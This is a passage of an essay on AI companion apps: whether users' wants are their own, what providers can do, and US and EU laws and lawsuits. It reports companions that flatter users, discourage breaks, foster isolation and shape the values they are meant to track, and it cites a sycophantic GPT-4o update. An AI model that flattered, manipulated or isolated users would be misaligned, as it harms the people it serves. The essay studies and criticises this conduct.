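**Commitment.** Economists who study present bias would offer Sam, at noon, a free time limit that starts the next day. Regretful Sam would probably accept, as most participants did in the experiment on digital addiction. Accepting shows that Sam's plans and actions conflict, but not that Sam rejects the want altogether, since someone can love a story and still want to stop at eleven.

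Refusing is harder to interpret because the test can't distinguish between different reasons for it. Weekly Sam refuses because there is nothing to limit, isolated Sam because the evenings seem worth it, and a naive person with present bias because they expect to stop unaided tomorrow.

**Comparison.** Researchers can also ask what people would want if the system hadn't acted on them. The proposals for natural preference shifts rely on this comparison, and the four-week trial with UK adults made it by randomly assigning people to warmer or colder versions of an AI. This is the most direct test on the list of whether a system induced a want. But a trial gives an average effect and can't show what a particular person would have wanted, or whether the change was welcome. Weekly Sam wouldn't long for Sundays with this crew if the app had never introduced them, but that doesn't make the longing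 unwelcome.

**Restored options.** Elster's remarks on reversibility and Khader's definition of adaptive preferences both suggest giving Sam good alternatives and seeing what Sam chooses. If Sam moved to day shifts and lived near a choir that welcomes beginners, for example, but still chose the role-play on some evenings, that would be good evidence that Sam doesn't value it only because nothing else is available.

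Few researchers could arrange a new job and a social life for someone, and a single invitation wouldn't be enough for a Sam who is out of practice. An isolated Sam would have the options, but they wouldn't seem real until someone corrected Sam's beliefs about other people.

### When the companion shapes the reflection

Most of these tests need Sam to reflect at some point, and a companion can influence that too. People learn what they are like partly from how others respond to them. In the example of Leuenberger (2026), in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, someone whose jokes get laughs may come to think of themselves as funny. Leuenberger asks what happens when the other party is an AI. The objection that follows for the tests can be put in four steps:

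1. When people reflect on a want, they rely on beliefs about themselves and others, and on standards for how to live.
2. A companion that someone talks to every night can supply or strengthen some of those beliefs and standards.
3. So a companion that induces a want can also induce approval of it.
4. In that case, the approval is poor evidence that the want is the person's own.

Suppose Sam, who is isolated, asks, "Do I want to be someone who spends every evening here?" Sam answers, "Yes, because I'm a private person and others tend to let me down." Both beliefs may have come from the AI companion. It could have produced them just by agreeing with Sam each time Sam felt hurt, without lying or having any strategy.

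Companions may be particularly bad at correcting such beliefs because, as Leuenberger points out, they know only what the user tells them. They can't watch the user at work or talk to a mutual friend. A friend who had been at the breakfast might tell Sam that everyone was pleased Sam came. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) similarly argue in *The Intercepted Self* that a companion responds from within the user's own perspective, while people come to understand themselves partly by being seen from outside. They also think a system might fix people in their existing preferences or exploit the fact that preferences change, whichever kept them engaged.

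*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) explains a serious problem for tests like Frankfurt's. If manipulation or an oppressive upbringing produced all of someone's attitudes, those attitudes could support each other perfectly and the person still wouldn't be autonomous. The standard example is a wife who has learned to put her husband's wishes before her own and does so willingly. Philosophers who want to count such cases as failures of autonomy have to add a condition from outside the person's attitudes, either on how the attitudes arose or on what they may contain.

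But the objection may apply too broadly, because parents, friends and books also supply the beliefs people use when they reflect. If that were enough to discredit reflection, nobody could be said to endorse anything. A companion can also improve reflection. Leuenberger compares conversations with a companion to keeping a diary, and thinks they can help people notice inconsistencies, discuss things that would shock or bore a friend, and safely try out other ways of being. Weekly Sam may have learned from playing a cautious captain that Sam likes being in charge.

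So the amount of influence can't be what discredits isolated Sam's approval. It matters more that nearly all the influence comes from one source, which rarely disagrees and has helped to remove the people who would. We don't know how common this is. Leuenberger, and Schiller and colleagues, give reasons to expect such effects but don't measure them. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't turn people against others, but we can't infer from that what a year of such conversations would do.

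### The Anchoring Problem

Suppose Sam told the companion in January about wanting to make three friends by the end of the year. In September, Sam says that friends aren't worth the trouble. Lang calls the difficulty of deciding whether to follow Sam's earlier or current values the *Anchoring Problem*. An AI adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values a person started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever the person values now.

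Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they would like to be, and gives advice meant to bring them closer together. If the user then disowns the values in the models, there are three possible explanations:

- The models were wrong from the start.
- The user's values have really changed.
- The user still holds the old values but finds them hard to live up to, or doesn't know their own mind.

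Dropping anchor is a mistake in the second case, as is chasing the horizon in the third. A lapsed vegetarian who says that vegetarianism asks too much may have reconsidered or may be making excuses. Graff suggests why past plans should have some weight. If Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French, her life is more autonomous if she follows through or *knowingly* drops the plan than if she keeps drifting off to concerts.

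Lang proposes *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser points out the inconsistency and asks what changed, rather than overruling the user or simply agreeing. It expects a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and hard to account for. Guilt or a sense of having betrayed oneself suggests that the old value is still there, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests a real change. Neither sign is conclusive, and the adviser should leave its models unchanged when the evidence is unclear.

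This seems a sensible way to talk to regretful Sam. For isolated Sam, the signs are misleading because they match those of a genuine change of values: Sam feels no guilt about giving up on friends and finds the January plan rather embarrassing. If the adviser is the same companion that discouraged the friendships, it is also helping to judge a change it helped to cause.

Lang uses the term *Interference Problem* for the risk that an adviser shapes the values it is supposed to track. He thinks the risk is highest for people who consult the adviser constantly, defer to it, and are impressionable or socially isolated. He suggests that advisers should by default influence people as little as they can, and points out that advertisers and friends already influence people's values. But advertisers and friends compete with one another for influence, and when Sam is isolated, the companion has few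 competitors left.

### Asking earlier, later or through someone else

One reply is that the app could ask Sam at sign-up, before the companion has had any influence, how Sam would feel about coming to use it every night or seeing less of other people. The Sam who ended up isolated would probably have objected then to losing every friend.

But the earlier Sam may have been lonely, badly informed, or wrong about what would prove valuable. Nobody can fully foresee some changes, and Lang notes that people are allowed to revise wills and withdraw consent because it is normal for values to change. If the early answer were binding, a Sam who dreaded choir practice could never become a singer. The early answer works better as a reason to ask questions later, when Sam's behaviour departs from it.

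Someone could also ask Sam *after a break* of a few weeks, which would weaken the habit and stop the notifications. In the first few days, Sam may miss the companion so badly that any answer reflects the craving. Even a longer break doesn't correct a false belief. If isolated Sam spends three weeks alone in the flat, still convinced that colleagues are insincere, Sam will probably want the companion back more than ever. So the break needs to include some company, which makes it a version of the restored-options test.

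Third, Sam could reflect with *someone who has no stake* in the answer, such as a counsellor or an old friend. Unlike the companion, this person can compare what Sam says with what other people say. But they may be prejudiced. A counsellor who thinks role-play is childish could talk weekly Sam out of a good hobby. Another chatbot might have no financial interest in Sam's answer and still agree with whatever Sam said. Isolated Sam, who most needs an independent view, has the fewest people to ask.

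These replies have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If Sam approved of the role-play before starting, after a month without it and with friends around, and in a long talk with a sceptical sister, we would have little reason left to suspect that the companion had produced the approval. If the answers differ, that alone doesn't show which is right.

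Graff offers a way to criticise a company even when nobody can prove that it distorted a particular person's wants. Exposing someone to asbestos is wrong whether or not that person develops cancer. Similarly, a platform can wrong its users by predictably and avoidably putting their autonomy at risk. Doubt about isolated Sam's case is therefore no defence for a product that routinely discourages friendships, though this doesn't settle what Sam should do.

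### The six tests applied to three versions of Sam

The results in the table are the likeliest ones given how the three cases are described. Other details could change them.

| Test | Weekly Sam | Regretful Sam | Isolated Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Endorses the want | Rejects the nightly pull | Endorses the want |
| History | Accepts how it arose | Objects to the prompts, may still love the story | Unclear, because the companion may have impaired Sam's reflection |
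| Full information | Adviser approves | Adviser recommends shorter evenings | Adviser recommends seeing friends |
| Commitment | Has no need of a limit | Accepts a limit | Refuses a limit |
| Comparison | Would not want this story without the app | Would want fewer late nights | Would want more human company |
| Restored options | Keeps the role-play alongside other things | Probably keeps it, but less often | Refuses company at first, may accept it once false beliefs are corrected |

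Only the comparison test gives any sign that weekly Sam's want is induced, and relying on that test alone would mean objecting to every good novel. The other tests suggest that Sam endorses the want.

The tests also largely agree about regretful Sam, as long as the tester separates two wants. Sam endorses wanting the story but not wanting to continue it at one in the morning. The commitment test is the most useful here because it lets Sam keep the want for the story and restrain the want to continue late at night.

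Isolated Sam passes the reflection and commitment tests, which depend on Sam's present point of view. The results look worse when the tester changes what Sam knows, supplies other options, or compares Sam with someone the companion didn't influence. A company that only asked its users whether they were happy with their use, and offered limits to those who weren't, would find nothing wrong.

The same pattern can occur in a life that nobody should interfere with. A woman who enters a convent may come to want things she would never have wanted outside it. She endorses the change, would refuse any limit on it, and sees little of her old friends. She differs from isolated Sam in that she knew the convent would try to change her and agreed to it, and, if all is well, nobody deceived her about the people she left behind. Isolated Sam agreed only to a story about a cargo ship. Sam stays in every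 night because of a belief about some colleagues, which somebody could check by asking them.

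## How products, developers and laws can protect users

A company can't run six tests on every user, and it usually couldn't tell isolated Sam from a contented hobbyist by looking at its records. It can still choose designs that barely inconvenience weekly Sam and help the other two. Governments have started to require some of these designs, mostly for children.

### Changes a provider could make

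A rating given during a conversation measures how a reply felt. A company could instead ask Sam the next morning whether the session was time well spent, train a reward model to predict the answer, and train the companion using that prediction as the reward. Suppose Sam would rate a cliffhanger 9 out of 10 at midnight but 4 the next morning, and a quiet end to the chapter 7 at midnight and 8 the next morning. A companion trained on the morning ratings would learn to end the chapter quietly and let Sam leave, rather than write the cliffhangers that midnight ratings would reward.

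The trial with UK adults gives some indirect support for collecting ratings later. People's preference for the warm versions shrank over the month, so late ratings would have given a developer less reason to add warmth. After a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but there seems to be no published trial of a companion trained on delayed ratings. Delayed ratings would miss people who quit in disgust, because they don't answer next week's survey. A rating of a whole evening also doesn't show which of a hundred messages led to it.

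Delay also helps only if Sam's judgement recovers in the meantime. Regretful Sam's judgement has recovered by breakfast, but isolated Sam would still approve a month later. The penalty on unsafe preference shifts suits isolated Sam better, though researchers have tried it only in simulation.

Limits that people set in advance have better evidence behind them. In the 2020 experiment on digital addiction, a tool for setting such limits reduced social media use. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with AI companions.

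A reminder to stop is a weaker measure and can backfire. The sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied did, apparently because they changed what a video feed recommended. The result may not apply to a chat with one character, which has no feed, but it is still a good reason to test reminders before relying on them.

A provider could also give stories an end. Sam and the companion might agree at the start that the voyage will last twelve chapters, and the app could wait for Sam to propose another. There appears to be no trial of this either, although one would be easy to run. A company could randomly give some users a story with an ending and others an endless one, then compare how the two groups slept and whether they came back. Companies may be reluctant because the end of a story is a convenient moment to cancel.

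Letting users leave when they say goodbye is the easiest of these measures. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in 2025 suggest that it works, and Flourish's record in their audit shows that an app can do it consistently.

Pointing people towards human contact takes more skill. A companion that suggests every night that Sam join a club will soon become irritating, because Sam has already thought of that. It could instead ask how breakfast with the colleagues went, or offer to pause the voyage on choir night. When isolated Sam says the invitation was only polite, it could suggest asking the colleagues whether they meant it. Trials have compared chatbots with human contact, but none seems to have tested a companion that encourages people to seek that contact.

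### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Some developers publish what they want their models to do. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic tries to give its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It applies a standard close to the reflection test, under which people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while caring that the person has other support too. Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

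The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more emphasis on contact with other people. Its section on respecting real-world ties tells models to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, even with users who treat the assistant as a companion. OpenAI added principles for teenagers that December.

The difference matters for Sam, who is isolated and endorses staying in every night. A model that looked after Sam's ties to other people would flag a problem that a model checking only for endorsement would not. The two documents are closer in practice, because Askell and colleagues also count fostering isolation as harmful. But they count moralising and paternalism as disrespectful too, so Claude has to weigh the risk of fostering isolation against the risk of being disrespectful.

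A written policy is weak evidence of behaviour. Anthropic accepts that Claude's outputs may not always live up to its constitution. By February 2025, OpenAI's spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but two months later the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered people. More recent results are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour among the models that Liao and colleagues tested as companions, but Kirk and colleagues found that models had become more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies also don't govern companion apps that run on other companies' models, and the worst performer in Liao and colleagues' test was an open model that any app can use.

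### Companion laws in New York and California

New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, as Mitrani explains in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services, and they risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day. They must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026).

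California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) requires operators to have a crisis protocol for all users and to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps against sexual material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

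Neither law stops a companion from pleading with Sam at bedtime, or a company from training it to keep users in the app longer. An earlier draft of California's law would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required independent audits, according to an analysis for the state legislature, but the final law does neither. Late amendments also limited the three-hourly reminder that the companion is artificial to users known to be minors. The bill lost some of its supporters because of the amendments, according to a later analysis for the legislature.

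Both states did much more for children in 2026. On 28 October, New York's governor signed a law banning a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that talk to under-18s, starting on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) lists all twelve. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces its text. The table compares these laws with the protections for adults.

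| Feature | Adults in either state | Children in New York from January 2027 | Children in California from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the companion is AI | Yes, but in California only if it could pass for human | Yes, with a ban on suggesting it is human | Yes, repeated in long chats |
| Claims to have feelings | No rule | Banned | Operator must try to prevent them |
| Flattery | No rule | Banned | Operator must try to prevent excessive praise |
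| Discouraging breaks | No rule | No specific rule, but a ban on emotional appeals | Operator must try to prevent it |
| Push notifications | No rule | No specific rule | Off unless a parent turns them on |
| Memory of earlier chats | No rule | No use of personal matters from earlier sessions | Off unless a parent turns it on, with some exceptions from age 16 |
| Time limits | None | None | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |

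The two states would treat a 17-year-old Sam quite differently. New York bans outputs suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human, so on a plain reading it could not play the ship's navigator. An earlier draft, New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would even have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I". In California, Sam could role-play the voyage for an hour at a time. The cook could probably still love the navigator in the story, but neither character could show romantic interest in Sam.

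Some of these rules fit the evidence better than others. The ban on discouraging breaks addresses behaviour that researchers have found in popular apps. The restrictions on memory have less support. Memory made almost no difference to liking or wellbeing in the trial with UK adults, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models a profile of the user made them more sycophantic. The time limits are round numbers and don't appear to be based on a trial. The daily limit also covers only one operator's chatbots, so a teenager can switch to another company's after two hours.

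Enforcement also has gaps. In New York, only the attorney general can sue under the new law, whereas the January draft would have let injured users sue too. California requires independent audits from 2029, but operators with revenue below $500 million, probably including most dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032. Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that the California law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most new duties begin on 1 July. The law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors on the earlier date, so children in California appear to lose their break reminders for six months, seemingly by accident.

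### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.

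This is close to the definition of exploitation used for Sam, except that nobody has to profit. But the harm must be significant. A navigator who delays Sam's bedtime by eighty seconds doesn't cause significant harm, so a lawyer would have to show that many such delays add up to it. The Act doesn't name loneliness as a vulnerability, although a court might accept that being isolated in a new city is a social situation. If Sam stays up because the videos are gripping, with no deception or hidden influence, the ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply.

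The European Commission has been working on a Digital Fairness Act that would deal with addictive design more directly. It consulted the public on the act in 2025, but the act isn't law yet.

### Liability for addictive feeds

The first big test of addictive design in the United States was a jury trial, *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed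 notices of appeal in July.

Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects companies from liability for what other people post. The distinction between an engaging feature and an addictive one could therefore matter a great deal in the thousands of similar lawsuits. Section 230 might protect companion makers less, because their own systems write the characters' lines, but the law on this is not settled.

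A verdict about one woman gives companies a financial reason to look for harm that doesn't appear in their engagement figures. It doesn't show what feeds do to an average user. It also doesn't establish exploitation, because negligence requires carelessness and harm, but not that the company gained anything.

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a California law, AB 1709, that requires platforms to stop offering under-16s tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay, or else bar these users entirely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it would amount to a ban on social media for under-16s and cut them off from essential information and experiences.

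### What happened at Character.AI

Character.AI went further than any of these laws in late 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It phased in the change over about a month, starting with a limit of two hours a day. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the company called these "extraordinary steps". There seems to be no published study of what the teenagers did instead. Some may have called a friend and others moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

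In October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a court supervises the reorganisation or sale of a business. Its assets included its users' conversations. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), and people often talk with its characters for weeks or months. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of these conversations. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the archive included the chats of 2.1 million minors. Officials said some of these chats were explicit (Bell, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*, 2026).

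The attorneys general say the company had promised users it would never sell their data. The company planned to hold the auction on 1 December. Constantin adds that the only disclosed bidder was one day old when it was selected.

Someone who told a character about a failing marriage may therefore find that the record now belongs to a company they never chose. That company can change the character, or learn from years of chats what keeps each person talking. From July 2027, Adam's Law will forbid operators to sell children's personal information, but it has no such rule for adults whose age the operator has established. Neither of California's companion laws requires a provider to warn users before it shuts a companion down.

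### Whether protection is paternalism

Paternalism means restricting what people do for their own good. The case against it here runs roughly as follows:

1. Adults may spend their evenings as they like if they harm nobody else.
2. Outsiders often misjudge how a life is going, especially an unusual one.
3. A limit meant for people in trouble also restricts people who aren't.
4. So neither companies nor governments should impose limits on how adults escape.

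Khader's examples make the second step hard to deny, since a night worker with a long-running story can look sadder from outside than he is. Evidence also supports the third step, since self-control problems add very little to some people's social media use and a great deal to other people's. A compulsory two-hour limit would be a nuisance to many people, a relief to some, and cruel to the housebound man whose interactive expedition is the best part of his day.

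Optional limits avoid most of this. Regretful Sam can accept one and weekly Sam can ignore it. People tend to keep defaults, as employees did with their pension plans, so a critic might say that a limit that is on by default is hardly optional. But autoplay is also a default, and somebody has to choose one. Who can lift the limit, and when, matters more. A limit that Sam can lift for tomorrow but not for tonight leaves Sam in charge, while one that only the company can lift takes the decision away.

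The drawback is that isolated Sam would refuse. Rules about the companion's conduct would help Sam more and are less open to the objection. If the law forbade companions to tell users, without any basis, that their colleagues are insincere, Sam could still spend every night aboard the ship. The rule would limit the company's influence over that choice but leave the choice to Sam. Some adults want a character who begs them to stay, and an app could let them switch that on, as long as the character stops when they step out of the story.

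American companion laws mostly apply such rules only to children, and require little more than a notice and a crisis protocol for adults. States can still use general consumer protection law, and Levy reports that eight sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that its chatbot deceived adults. But a lonely 25-year-old can be as easy to manipulate as a 17-year-old, and neither would lose anything of value if chatbots were banned from guilt-tripping users at bedtime.

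Stricter rules for minors are easier to defend when they restrict time or features. Teenagers have less experience of what a habit does to them, and Beshears and colleagues expect choices to be misleading when people lack experience. Society also already limits what teenagers can buy. But the rules have drawbacks. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly a third of teenagers said that talking with an AI companion was at least as satisfying as talking with friends. That is worrying if the companion has put them off their friends, but it may be true for a teenager with unkind classmates. Adam's Law also lets only parents change the default settings, which won't help a child who gets on badly with them.

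Adam's Law also affects adults, because an operator must determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. Eichen and Leong expect that apps will mostly rely on an age signal from the phone, but that websites may need methods such as facial analysis or identity documents, since under proposed regulations a user's own word is not enough. An adult Sam who declined such a check could end up with a one-hour limit. OpenAI supports the law, perhaps partly because a large company can check ages more cheaply than a small one.

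Taking an AI companion away abruptly can also hurt the people that a rule is meant to protect. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users wrote that they felt they had lost a partner. The volunteers who gave up AI for two weeks in the study by Zhao and colleagues did well on average, but few of them used it for company, so dependent users could fare much worse. A provider that has to remove a companion could announce the date in advance, let people save their conversations and give them time to finish their stories. There seems to be no trial of whether these steps would soften the loss, although Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that users may need them at short notice.
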